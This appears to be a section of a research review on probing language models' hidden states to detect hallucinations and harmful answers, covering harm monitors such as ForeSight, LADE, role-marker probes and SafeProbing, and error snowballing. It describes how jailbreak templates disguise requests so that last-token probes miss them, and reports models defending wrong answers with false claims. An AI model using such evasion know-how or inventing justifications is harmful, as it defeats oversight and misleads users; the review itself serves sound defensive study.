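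Llama's own output did make its errors harder to detect here, even for methods that don't use hidden states. Cutting its answers after the first sentence raised the average AUC of semantic entropy, which is calculated from sampled answers, from 0.531 to 0.749. Much of the late decline therefore seems to come from irrelevant text that would obscure the answer for any method. Which position a monitor should use still depends on what it is meant to catch. In the nationality example, the first sentence is the wrong answer "No", but the complete reply ends with the right one.

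### Recall of knowledge or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, so even a clear and lasting signal may not show whether an answer is true. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago. The same association produces a correct answer when the question is about where Obama studied.

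The group collected 12,293 short factual completions from each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities moved. If the probabilities moved more than the average for correct answers, the group called the error an associated hallucination, because the model was relying on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

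A probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for associated errors was only 0.69. For Mistral, the AUCs were 0.92 and 0.63. A single score for all errors can hide this weakness. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe with these two AUCs would score about 0.89 overall. Associated errors are more common on subjects the model has learned the most about. Among the best-known subjects, 14% of Llama's completions were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

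Orgad and colleagues tried to predict what kind of error a model would make on a trivia question. Their AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer.

The objection is strong, but it does not show that the signal reflects recall alone, since 0.69 and 0.63 are still better than guessing. It also concerns completions of a few words. In longer answers, a model may signal uncertainty after making up a claim, which short completions cannot show. The objection matters to the question of overwriting mainly because it changes what the earlier assessment might represent. A high score just after the prompt may mean that the model has found something to say about Obama, which would still be true after it wrote "Chicago".

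### How much is output confidence?

A probe may also be detecting the model's confidence in its next token, which can be calculated from the output probabilities. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured this overlap in 14 models. Linear probes predicted the loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael then removed the part of the correlation between the probes' predictions and the loss that could be explained by the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the hidden state.

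In GPT-2, the first control reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for the entropy of the next-token probabilities reduced it to 0.211. Across the 14 models, the first control removed 60.3% of the signal on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama kept a clear signal beyond confidence, but the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions did not.

This figure should not be applied directly to factual answers. Loss is calculated from the output probabilities, so we would expect a large overlap with confidence, but a model can be very confident about a capital city and still be wrong. On factual questions, the overlap varies widely. Luo and colleagues tested a probe on Mistral-7B using PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. The probe had an AUC of 0.874, and the lowest logit among the answer tokens did almost as well, at 0.871. On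 Natural Questions, the probe scored 0.736 and the logit 0.544. The probes of Orgad and colleagues also did much better than this logit measure on the pronoun puzzles, scoring 0.93 against 0.61 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Confidence could still account for some of the rise and fall during an answer. After "The capital of Connecticut", almost any model will predict "is" with high confidence, whether or not it can name the capital. A probe that partly reads confidence would therefore get little information from the stock phrases and more from the city's name. Probing at every position with confidence held constant, as Carmichael did for loss, would show how much of the dip remains.

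Confidence may also be the part of the signal that carries over to new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely beat the logits alone on another, except when the tasks needed similar skills. In a harder test by Mrykhin and Malykh, linear probes trained on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medicine) scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on the third. Kossen and colleagues found that probes for semantic entropy transferred better than probes trained directly on correctness, with an AUC 2 to 11 points higher for detecting wrong answers on unfamiliar question sets.

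## Judgements of harm read at the start and during an answer

When a model refuses a harmful request, the request is harmful but the answer is not. A probe for "harm" may therefore predict whether the request is harmful, whether the finished answer will be harmful, or whether the text written so far is harmful. Four studies of text models recommend reading at four different positions, but much of their apparent disagreement arises because they label different things as harmful.

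### Forecasting the finished answer

Wang and colleagues apply a method called ForeSight at h_1 to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to requests from five safety benchmarks. Three judge models labelled each answer without seeing the request, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three agreed.

ForeSight first fits a linear classifier to h_1 at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It keeps the smallest set of hidden-state dimensions that makes up 35% of the total contribution to the classifier's decision. It then groups dimensions that rise and fall together across the training examples and replaces each group with its average. Layers whose classifiers did well on validation data get more weight, and a small neural network makes the final prediction from the averages.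 For Llama on the HarmEval benchmark, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised the F1 score from about 74 to about 79.

| Model | HarmEval | S-Eval | CatQA | ToxicChat | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 79.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.1 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 |

ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of these ten settings. The baselines included dedicated safety classifiers that took the request and the first ten tokens of the answer as input.

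Some of the Qwen scores rest on very few harmful answers. The three judges unanimously called only 9 of Qwen's 550 HarmEval answers harmful. ForeSight's accuracy of 98.94% and F1 of 83.06 on these answers are consistent with one mistake in a test set of 94, of which only one or two were harmful, if F1 is the average over the two classes. The judges unanimously called 159 of Llama's answers on the same benchmark harmful, so its scores are more reliable.

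To test whether the signal lasts, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on h_1 using HarmEval and applied it unchanged at later positions. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable on Llama but declined on Qwen. The decline is hard to interpret because about 98% of the Qwen answers in this set were harmless. Missing every harmful answer would lower accuracy by only about two points, so any larger drop would have to involve false alarms. Those could arise simply because the scores had drifted past a threshold chosen for h_1.

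The same probe's lower accuracy at h_0 may not be due only to the change of position. If the software draws the first token at random, h_0 cannot contain the result of the draw, which seems to affect whether the answer is harmful. In a small test, the researchers redrew the first token for 25 requests that Llama had answered harmfully. ForeSight found a low-risk first token for 21 of them, and 17 of the final answers were safe. The researchers did not compare this with redrawing the token and ignoring the score, so some answers might have become safe anyway.

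The evidence that the direction ForeSight finds controls the answer is weak. With the first token held fixed, editing h_1 to lower the predicted risk reduced the share of harmful answers from 79.3% to 70.0%. A random edit reduced it to 74.4%, about half as much. The probe's predictions also seem to depend partly on the request, since one of its typical errors is a false alarm when a sensitive request gets a safe answer. Its performance also depends on the kind of request it was trained on. Llama probes trained on one benchmark had average F1 scores between 42 and 59 on the other four.

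### Three positions compared

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents LADE, a method that predicts whether the request is harmful from the model's probabilities for the first token. These probabilities come from h_0, but LADE doesn't need access to hidden states.

The researchers compared these probabilities for 253 harmful requests with those for XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. They kept the 500 tokens whose average probability differed most between the two groups. LADE takes a new request's probabilities for those tokens, rescales them to add up to 1, and measures their average distance from those of the five most similar harmful examples. It blocks the request if that distance is below a threshold. Accuracy was 97% with all 500 tokens but 45% with only the most informative one, so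 most of the information lies in words that the model would probably not have written.

To test later positions, Lee and colleagues let the model write its most probable token and repeated the reading:

| Output positions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.9657 |
| Second only | 0.9222 |
| Third only | 0.8449 |
| First and second | 0.9651 |
| All three | 0.9523 |

The second position here is h_1, where ForeSight reads, so LADE does better at h_0 than at h_1, while ForeSight's probe does worse at h_0. These results are compatible because the prompt alone determines whether a request is harmful, but the first token can help determine whether the answer will be harmful.

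Lee and colleagues link the decline to "shallow" safety training, which mainly changes how a model begins its answers. As evidence, they show that LADE's average accuracy was 68% on the base version of Gemma-7B and 94% on the instruction-tuned version. On the base version, LADE detected none of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. But the signal is more than a preference for refusal words. Llama-3-8B refused 234 of the 253 harmful requests, and when the researchers rebuilt LADE from the 19 that the model did not refuse, the detection rate stayed at 96.5%.

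The size of the decline is less certain than the table suggests, because Lee and colleagues do not specify whether they chose new tokens, examples and thresholds for each position. In a separate test, changing only the threshold, so that it covered 85% of the harmful examples instead of 90%, reduced accuracy from 0.9657 to 0.9330. That fall is three quarters as large as the drop between the first and second positions. Adding the later positions to the first also made LADE slightly worse, although an ideal classifier could have ignored them. LADE's distance measure counts every token, including uninformative ones, so a classifier with trained weights might be affected less.

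A harm signal can also fade before the model writes anything. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained probes at the last prompt token to recognise harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 95% of plainly worded requests but only 72% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other disguises. In all 87 missed cases where software could locate the original request within the template, the same probe, unchanged, detected harm at the request's own tokens.

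The probe also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, which weakens that result. Doda then modelled how the hidden states change from token to token across the user's message, training only on plainly worded requests. This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, and reduced false alarms on XSTest from 23% to 9.5%. The hidden states across the prompt therefore still contained useful evidence that the last-token probe missed. Since other people's words can hide a harmful request in this way, a similar decline during an answer need not happen because the model wrote the words itself.

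### Reading at a re-inserted role marker

In a chat transcript, special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins. The assistant's marker comes just before the answer, so h_0 is normally the hidden state at the end of this marker. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) insert the marker again partway through an answer and read the hidden state there.

The software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far, adds the marker and runs the model over these few extra tokens. It can reuse the cache, so the check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is. If the probe does not fire, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

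The researchers trained logistic-regression probes to tell harmful from benign continuations. They read a state every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into each answer, giving 600,000 training examples and 60,000 validation examples. They used a single probe for all depths, rather than training it at one position or fitting a separate probe at each. At the marker, validation accuracy exceeded 99.5% in model families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Probes at the last written token were consistently less accurate.

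Part of the marker's advantage may be that it is always the same, so the hidden state there varies less with the wording of the answer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a newline is also always the same, and Zhang and colleagues found that it gave a weaker signal than the marker's tokens.

The harmful and benign texts came from different sources, so a probe could have reached a high validation score by recognising their styles. Other tests make this less likely to be the main explanation. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of XSTest requests. Under four kinds of jailbreak, where the model wrote its own harmful answers, checking every 25 tokens reduced the attackers' success rate from over 50% to 2%.

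The marker also changes what the model writes. When Zhang and colleagues started Gemma 2 9B off with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue in 0.4% of AdvBench cases. When they inserted the marker at that point, it refused in 90.8%. A DeepSeek model refused less reliably at the marker, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers there, so the information was readable even when it did not lead to a refusal.

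The group also tracked features associated with refusal in Gemma 2 while the model processed one harmful answer. The features were almost inactive throughout the text and became active at the marker. This suggests that the model is more likely to refuse at the start of a new turn than in mid-sentence. However, the evidence comes from only one example, and the tool used to find the features was built for the base version of the model.

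### Checks while harmful text appears

SafeProbing, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, also adds text to a copy of the unfinished answer, but it needs no classifier on hidden states. (This is not the group behind the 2024 study of vision-language models.) The software adds "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The score is the average loss over the tokens of that last phrase:

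L = −(1/m) ∑ log p(d_i | x, y_≤t, s, d_<i), for i = 1, …, m

where s is the added opening and d_1, …, d_m are the tokens of the phrase. A low loss means that the model finds the warning fitting. The threshold is 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. If the loss falls below it at any check, the software stops the answer and returns a refusal.

The phrase and the threshold stay the same throughout the answer. In the main version, the model that calculates the loss has had extra training on about 900 examples, while the original model writes the answer. The extra training is not essential, since the original Qwen2.5-7B with the same threshold gave a safe result in an average of 90.3% of cases against three kinds of jailbreak, compared with 93.1% after training.

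Zhao and colleagues tested whether it was enough to check the finished answer. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that ended safely, using the trained version:

| Model | Jailbreak | No defence | One check at the end | Checks at 5% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7 | 28.8 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReNeLLM | 20.4 | 33.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DRA | 5.6 | 61.5 | 93.3 |
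| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2 | 86.9 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ReNeLLM | 0.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DRA | 15.6 | 91.0 | 98.1 |

Checking during the answer worked better in every case, by much more for Qwen than for Mistral. However, several checks also give the software more chances to catch something, and the comparison did not hold the false alarm rate equal between the two settings. False alarms were uncommon even with checks at 20% of tokens, when SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 harmless XSTest requests on Qwen and 11 on Mistral.

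The published examples show why timing matters, because the loss changed during an answer while the request stayed equally harmful. When asked for a guide to identity theft, Qwen began with a general introduction, where the loss was 4.37. During the instructions, the loss fell as low as 0.07, a typical probability of 93% per token. It rose to 5.29, or about 0.5% per token, in the final sentence, which described how organisations can protect themselves.

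The wording partly explains this. The word "this" naturally refers to the most recent text, and it would be odd to call advice on protecting people illegal. In another example, the loss rose to 5.91 after the model had added its own legal disclaimer, perhaps because a second warning would be redundant. A high loss at the end of an answer is therefore not evidence that the model has lost its assessment of the request, or even of the harmful instructions a few lines earlier.

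Zhao and colleagues argue that models recognise the harm as they write, but that the drive for fluent continuation overrides this recognition. The first claim has good support, since the original model's probabilities distinguish harmful from benign text. Zhao and colleagues did not test the second by intervening in the model. After someone adds "Note that this is", a model may assign a high probability to a warning even if it previously had no tendency to stop.

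### A recovered judgement or a new one

The results at the role marker could mean that the model returns to its original assessment of the request, or that it makes a new assessment of the harmful text, which is also in the context by then. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not show which, because the harmful texts in their tests followed harmful requests.

Let R be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not, and let T be the same for the text so far. In the simplest case, the probe's score at the marker is

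score = a + αR + βT + noise

where α is the contribution of the request and β that of the text. Comparing harmful text after a harmful request with benign text after a benign request reveals only the sum α + β. A large β with no contribution from the request would produce the same result as a large α with no contribution from the text.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for a new judgement. They plotted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions. At the start of the answer, the harmful and benign cases overlapped. As the text grew, the two groups moved apart at the marker but became more mixed at the last written token. This fits the idea that the text supplies the evidence for the judgement. However, a two-dimensional plot discards most of a hidden state, and a probe on the full state at the start might have separated the groups well. LADE's accuracy at the first position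 suggests that information distinguishing harmful from benign cases is often available there.

The missing case is a harmful request followed by innocuous text. Researchers could take a request for help with a burglary and a request for an essay about locks, and start both answers with the same paragraph on the history of locks. Any systematic difference at the marker must then come from the request. Adding harmful text after both requests completes the design:

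| | Innocuous text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | a | a + β |
| Harmful request | a + α | a + α + β |

The two rows differ by α and the two columns by β. If the probe activates on harmful text but does not distinguish the two requests when the text is innocuous, it is detecting harm in the text. If it activates on the burglary request after the paragraph about locks, information about the request is still present.

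The control should use many pairs of requests, and the innocuous text should be an equally natural reply to both requests in a pair. Otherwise the probe might detect a mismatch between request and reply. The control would also need a probe trained on cases where R and T vary independently, since one trained on the existing data may respond only to the text.

Repeating the comparison after 25, 100 and 500 tokens would test overwriting directly. If α shrinks as the innocuous text grows, even for a probe refitted at each depth, the request has become harder to read. Comparing the marker with the last written token would show whether this happens everywhere or only mid-sentence. If α remains large, blocking attention to the end of the prompt could help show whether the model is using its original assessment or rereading the request.

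SafeProbing's identity-theft example comes close to the missing case because it has a harmful request with a fairly innocuous beginning and end. The high losses there suggest that this particular reading depends mostly on the text. But there is no harmless request with the same text for comparison, and a warning phrase about the latest sentence is a poor way to look for an assessment of the request.

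### How the four results fit together

| Study | Label | Where it reads | Use across positions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Finished answer is harmful | Hidden states at h_1 | Fixed probe | Less accurate at h_0; later fairly stable on Llama, declining on Qwen |
| Lee and colleagues | Request is harmful | Probabilities for the first three tokens | Refitting not specified | Best at the first token |
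| Zhang and colleagues | Continuation is harmful | Hidden states at the role marker or last written token | One probe for all depths | Better at the marker |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text so far is harmful | Probability of a warning phrase | Same phrase and threshold | Best as harmful text appears |

Only LADE tracks an assessment of the request itself across positions, so its decline most resembles overwriting. But LADE uses output probabilities, so the assessment may still be readable in the hidden states. The other three labels depend at least partly on what the model writes, so a later reading can be better without recovering any earlier assessment.

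The direction that separates harmful from harmless continuations may also differ from the one that controls refusal. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe on hidden states averaged over the first few tokens after a prefill, and argues that the probe uses a different part of the hidden state from the refusal direction. If so, a model could clearly represent the harm in its answer even when its refusal signal is weak.

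Suppose someone asks for a guide to identity theft and the model complies. LADE should flag the request before the first word. Once the model has written "Certainly", ForeSight has more evidence for predicting a harmful answer. SafeProbing may give no signal during a polite introduction, a strong one during the instructions and none at a reassuring final sentence. A probe at the role marker should fire once the instructions have appeared. The proposed control would test whether it already fires during the introduction. If the model refuses instead, LADE should still correctly flag the request, and the other three should correctly report no harm.

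## How one error in an answer leads to others

When a model writes something false, the false text becomes input for the rest of the answer. This can cause further errors in two ways. The text may be unlike anything in the training data, so that the model continues it badly. Or the model may continue it all too well, by writing what would plausibly follow if the false statement were true. An early error that makes later ones more likely within the same answer is called snowballing. (Mistakes from earlier turns of a conversation can have a similar effect.)

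### Exposure bias

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem of unfamiliar text in recurrent networks, the usual language models before transformers. Such a network reads only correct text in training, so an early mistake of its own can put it in a state it has never reached, where another mistake is likely.

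Their remedy was to train the network partly on its own predictions. At each word of a training sentence, they randomly gave the network either the correct word or its own prediction as the next input, using predictions more often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 89.5 to 92.1. Using random words instead of predictions gave 90.9, so about half of the improvement may have come from training on noisier text in general.

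Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also pointed out a flaw in the remedy. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has already produced "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the network learns to write the word twice. Their method gradually let the network write more of each sentence itself and rewarded it for the quality of the finished sentence.

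### How much errors accumulate

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how large the original problem was, which better results from a new training method do not show. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia, gave it the opening of an article, and had it continue either from the real text or from text it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the model should do worse after its own text, and the gap should widen as that text gets longer.

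The gap between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own text was about 1% on most measures and did not widen between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own. Shuffling the words of the real text lowered quality more, but the quality recovered as the model kept writing.

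These results concern fluency more than truth. The automatic scores compared the continuations with other Wikipedia text, so basing a well-written paragraph on a false date would lower its score little, if at all.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. Let ε be a model's average error per token when it continues real text, measured as its divergence from a reference model. Over T tokens of its own text, the total error R lies between two limits:

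Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

Error accumulation can range from none to a steady increase in the error per token as the text gets longer. When a small GPT-2 model continued Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, the total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length.

The total error is less alarming than the shape of the curve. At 500 tokens, the upper limit is 500 times the lower one, but the measured error was only 61% above the lower limit when the model always chose the most probable token, and 39% above it with ordinary sampling. Always choosing the most probable token also made GPT-2 repeat statements such as "the blockade was broken on 23 December", so some of the accumulation is repetition.

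The two groups' results may disagree partly because Arora and colleagues followed the text for much longer. Another possible cause is their reference model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. They used it to evaluate GPT-2's odd text, on which its predictions may be unreliable. Neither group checked whether the statements in the text were true.

### Why independent errors are a poor model

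A well-known argument holds that long answers are almost bound to fail. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented it with this formula, where e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time. Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, but that it assumes errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. Some recent theory, such as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

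Real answers break both assumptions. Models sometimes correct themselves, as Llama did on the question about two men's nationality. Errors also depend on what came before. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this dependence by letting each expected earlier error add to the chance of failure at the current step:

q_t ≈ q̄(1 + c)^(t−1)

Here q̄ is the failure rate without earlier errors and c is the strength of their effect. If q̄ is 1% and c is 0.05, the failure rate at step 50 is about 11%. These values are invented, since the paper does not fit c to data. The sketch also leaves out the correction of earlier errors.

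*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, such as the name of a city, while most other tokens carry little risk. Concentration alone does not make a correct answer more likely. If five tokens in a 100-token answer each have a 20% error rate and the rest have none, the average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a correct answer is 33%, slightly lower than the 37% when every token has a 1% error rate. Long answers do better only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, which the paper also proposes.

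Self-correction may be hard to teach by example. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to correct errors inserted into written reasoning learned to correct those errors but not the ones they made themselves. Recovery from shuffled text, as in the experiment by He and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence that a model can recover from its own false statements.

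### The snowballing study of 2023

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied models that give a wrong answer and then defend it. (This is not the group behind Any-Depth Alignment.) They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? The numbers lay between 1,000 and 20,000, and all of them were prime.
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? None had.
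- Can a traveller get from one city to another, given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities? The answer was always no.

The models almost always answered before reasoning, with "Yes" or "No" as the first token in 98.40% of ChatGPT's answers and 95.67% of GPT-4's. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer cannot solve large prime-number or flight problems in a single step, so a model that answers at once often has to guess. ChatGPT was right 39.87% of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

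After a wrong answer, the models always went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 was not prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model, in a new session, whether the false claim alone was correct. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87.03%. They concluded that the models had made these claims to stay consistent with their first word.

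The experiment shows that the models could give the right verdict in another context. This knowledge may not have been active while they wrote the error, because a new session has a different prompt and therefore different hidden states. The claims were also all false, so a general tendency to reply "No" would raise both percentages.

This is not a clear case of overwriting either. If GPT-4 could not work out in one step whether 9677 is prime, it had no correct assessment of the question to overwrite. It failed to use its knowledge that 13 does not divide 9677, but that knowledge became relevant only once it had started a factorisation. A probe for divisibility at the token "13" could help show whether that information was present at the time.

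Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Many current models reason before answering by default, so the original error rates no longer apply to them. But snowballing could still happen when a model reasoned first. When GPT-4 got a question wrong after reasoning, its answer contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

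*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tests the effect of earlier text more directly by changing a factual claim the model has already made and letting it continue. This reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, so many of those errors depended on the earlier text. However, the models lacked the relevant knowledge, giving the right fact in only 2 of 111 cases when asked separately, and it made no detectable difference whether the replacement was true. One error can therefore lead to others even when the model has no correct knowledge to suppress.

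Errors may also snowball without a drive for consistency. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations. For example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film.

### Detecting the first false token

A monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty is most likely to detect an error at its start. Snel and Oh (2025) showed this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the logits for answers from Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, then tested how well simple measures such as entropy separated hallucinated tokens from other tokens.

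The AUC for detecting the first token of a hallucinated passage was close to 0.8 in all four models, but for later tokens it was only slightly above 0.5. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens were nearly undetectable by this method. Even the first token was much easier to detect in some answers than in others.

The drop can occur without the model becoming convinced of its error. Before a model names the capital of Connecticut, its probabilities may be spread over several cities. Once it has wrongly written "New", the next token, "Haven", is easy to predict. The later tokens of a correct name would also be easy to predict. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with other tokens, but they grouped the others by their position in the answer, not by their position within a true name or phrase. Comparing true and false names token by token would show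 how much of the drop is specific to hallucination.

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes, which predict correctness from hidden states, worked better at the last token of an answer than at the first. An error can therefore become easier to detect from the hidden states just as signs of it fade from the output probabilities.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

Low entropy can mean that a model is right or that it is confidently wrong. To separate these cases, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compares a model with a stronger one at each token. Let p_M(x) be the probability that the model gives to a candidate token x, and p_O(x) the probability that the stronger model gives it after the same text. Their disagreement is

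δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The average of δ, weighted by how likely the model is to write each token, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An average square always equals the squared average plus the variance, so

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the stronger model gives each 0.5. Then δ is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. The KL divergence is 0.37. Its square, 0.14, plus the variance of δ, 0.43, gives the average of δ², 0.57. The model's entropy is 0.33, less than half the maximum of 0.69, so the variance can be large even when the model is fairly confident.

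Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, write long factual answers. A version of Claude with web search checked each claim, and Qwen3-14B served as the stronger model. Entropy and disagreement both jumped at the first unsupported claim. The jump in entropy halved within one token, while the jump in KL divergence took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to halve and the jump in the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6.

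Disagreement therefore lasts only slightly longer than uncertainty. The 8-billion-parameter model made about one claim every 30 tokens, and by then a jump in disagreement that halves every 4.4 tokens has shrunk to about 1% of its original size. The standard deviation settled slightly higher than before the claim, at 0.82 compared with 0.75, but entropy rose by a similar proportion, from 0.57 to 0.63. The brief disagreement can hardly explain on its own why a claim 30 tokens later is false, but the false text is still in the context at that point.

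Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that a monitor could use, was also 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. Chakrabarti calculated it by checking whether 25 other answers to the same prompt supported, contradicted or did not address each claim. Those answers did not start from the same false statement. If a model invents a person and then gives that person a birthplace, the other answers might mention neither, which would make the semantic entropy of the birthplace zero. The lower values may therefore reflect how unusual the later claims were rather than greater confidence in them.

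To test whether the variance of δ causes errors, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities at tokens where the stronger model strongly preferred a different word. This reduced the variance without changing the average of δ. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% in six models. In OLMo-3-7B it fell from 60.6% to 39.4%, and in Llama-3.2-3B from 45.7% to 11.9%. Increasing the variance did not help in the Qwen and OLMo models, so the benefit probably did not come from merely disturbing the probabilities.

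These figures are upper estimates because Chakrabarti chose the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen and OLMo tests also used only about 20 answers per model. The stronger model determined where to intervene and which words to make less likely, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge. Making word choice less random at the same positions, without using the stronger model, would help measure how much.

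A further test applied the change only between two consecutive unsupported claims, and it prevented 21–60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence because the second claim was unsupported in every original answer. When Qwen3-8B's answers mix supported and unsupported claims, the claim after an unsupported one is also unsupported about half the time. Generating the second claim again without the change might therefore prevent about half of the errors, which is more than the 33–39% the change prevented.

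Chakrabarti describes the variance as invisible to the model itself. No one can calculate it from the model's output probabilities alone, because its definition includes the stronger model. But the hidden states might still contain information that predicts it, and Chakrabarti did not probe them. The stronger model is also an unreliable measure of truth, because it reads the same false text and its predictions may follow that text. The disagreement then disappears while the error remains. A classifier based on δ separated unsupported from supported tokens with an AUC of only 0.68 to 0.71.

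### A two-state model of false claims

Chakrabarti's counts make it possible to estimate how much snowballing adds to the number of errors. Let p be the chance that a claim is false if the previous claim was true, and q the chance that it is false if the previous claim was false. If a share s of claims is false at one point, the share at the next claim is

s′ = p(1 − s) + qs

In the long run the share stops changing. Setting s′ = s gives

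s = p / (1 − q + p)

In Qwen3-8B answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the chance that a claim was unsupported was 0.29 after a supported claim (p) and 0.50 after an unsupported one (q). Treating unsupported claims as false, the long-run share of false claims is 0.29/0.79, or about 37%. If a false claim had no effect on the next one, q and the long-run share would both be 0.29. Snowballing therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the share of false claims in this model.

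The effect of a single error fades quickly. After a false claim, the next is false 50% of the time, the one after that 40%, and the third 37%, which is the long-run rate. If models could never recover, q would be 1 and every long answer would end up entirely false, as the (1 − e)ⁿ argument assumes. Snowballing also clusters errors, so more answers have none. With these values, ten claims in a row are true 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% if errors were independent and equally common.

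The same calculation helps to assess Chakrabarti's claim that larger models snowball faster:

| Model | p | q | Ratio of q to p | q − p | Long-run share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 37% |

The claim is based on the ratio of q to p, which rises with model size. But from 1.7 billion parameters up, the difference between q and p hardly changes, and the ratio rises because p falls. Larger models make fewer false claims after both true and false claims.

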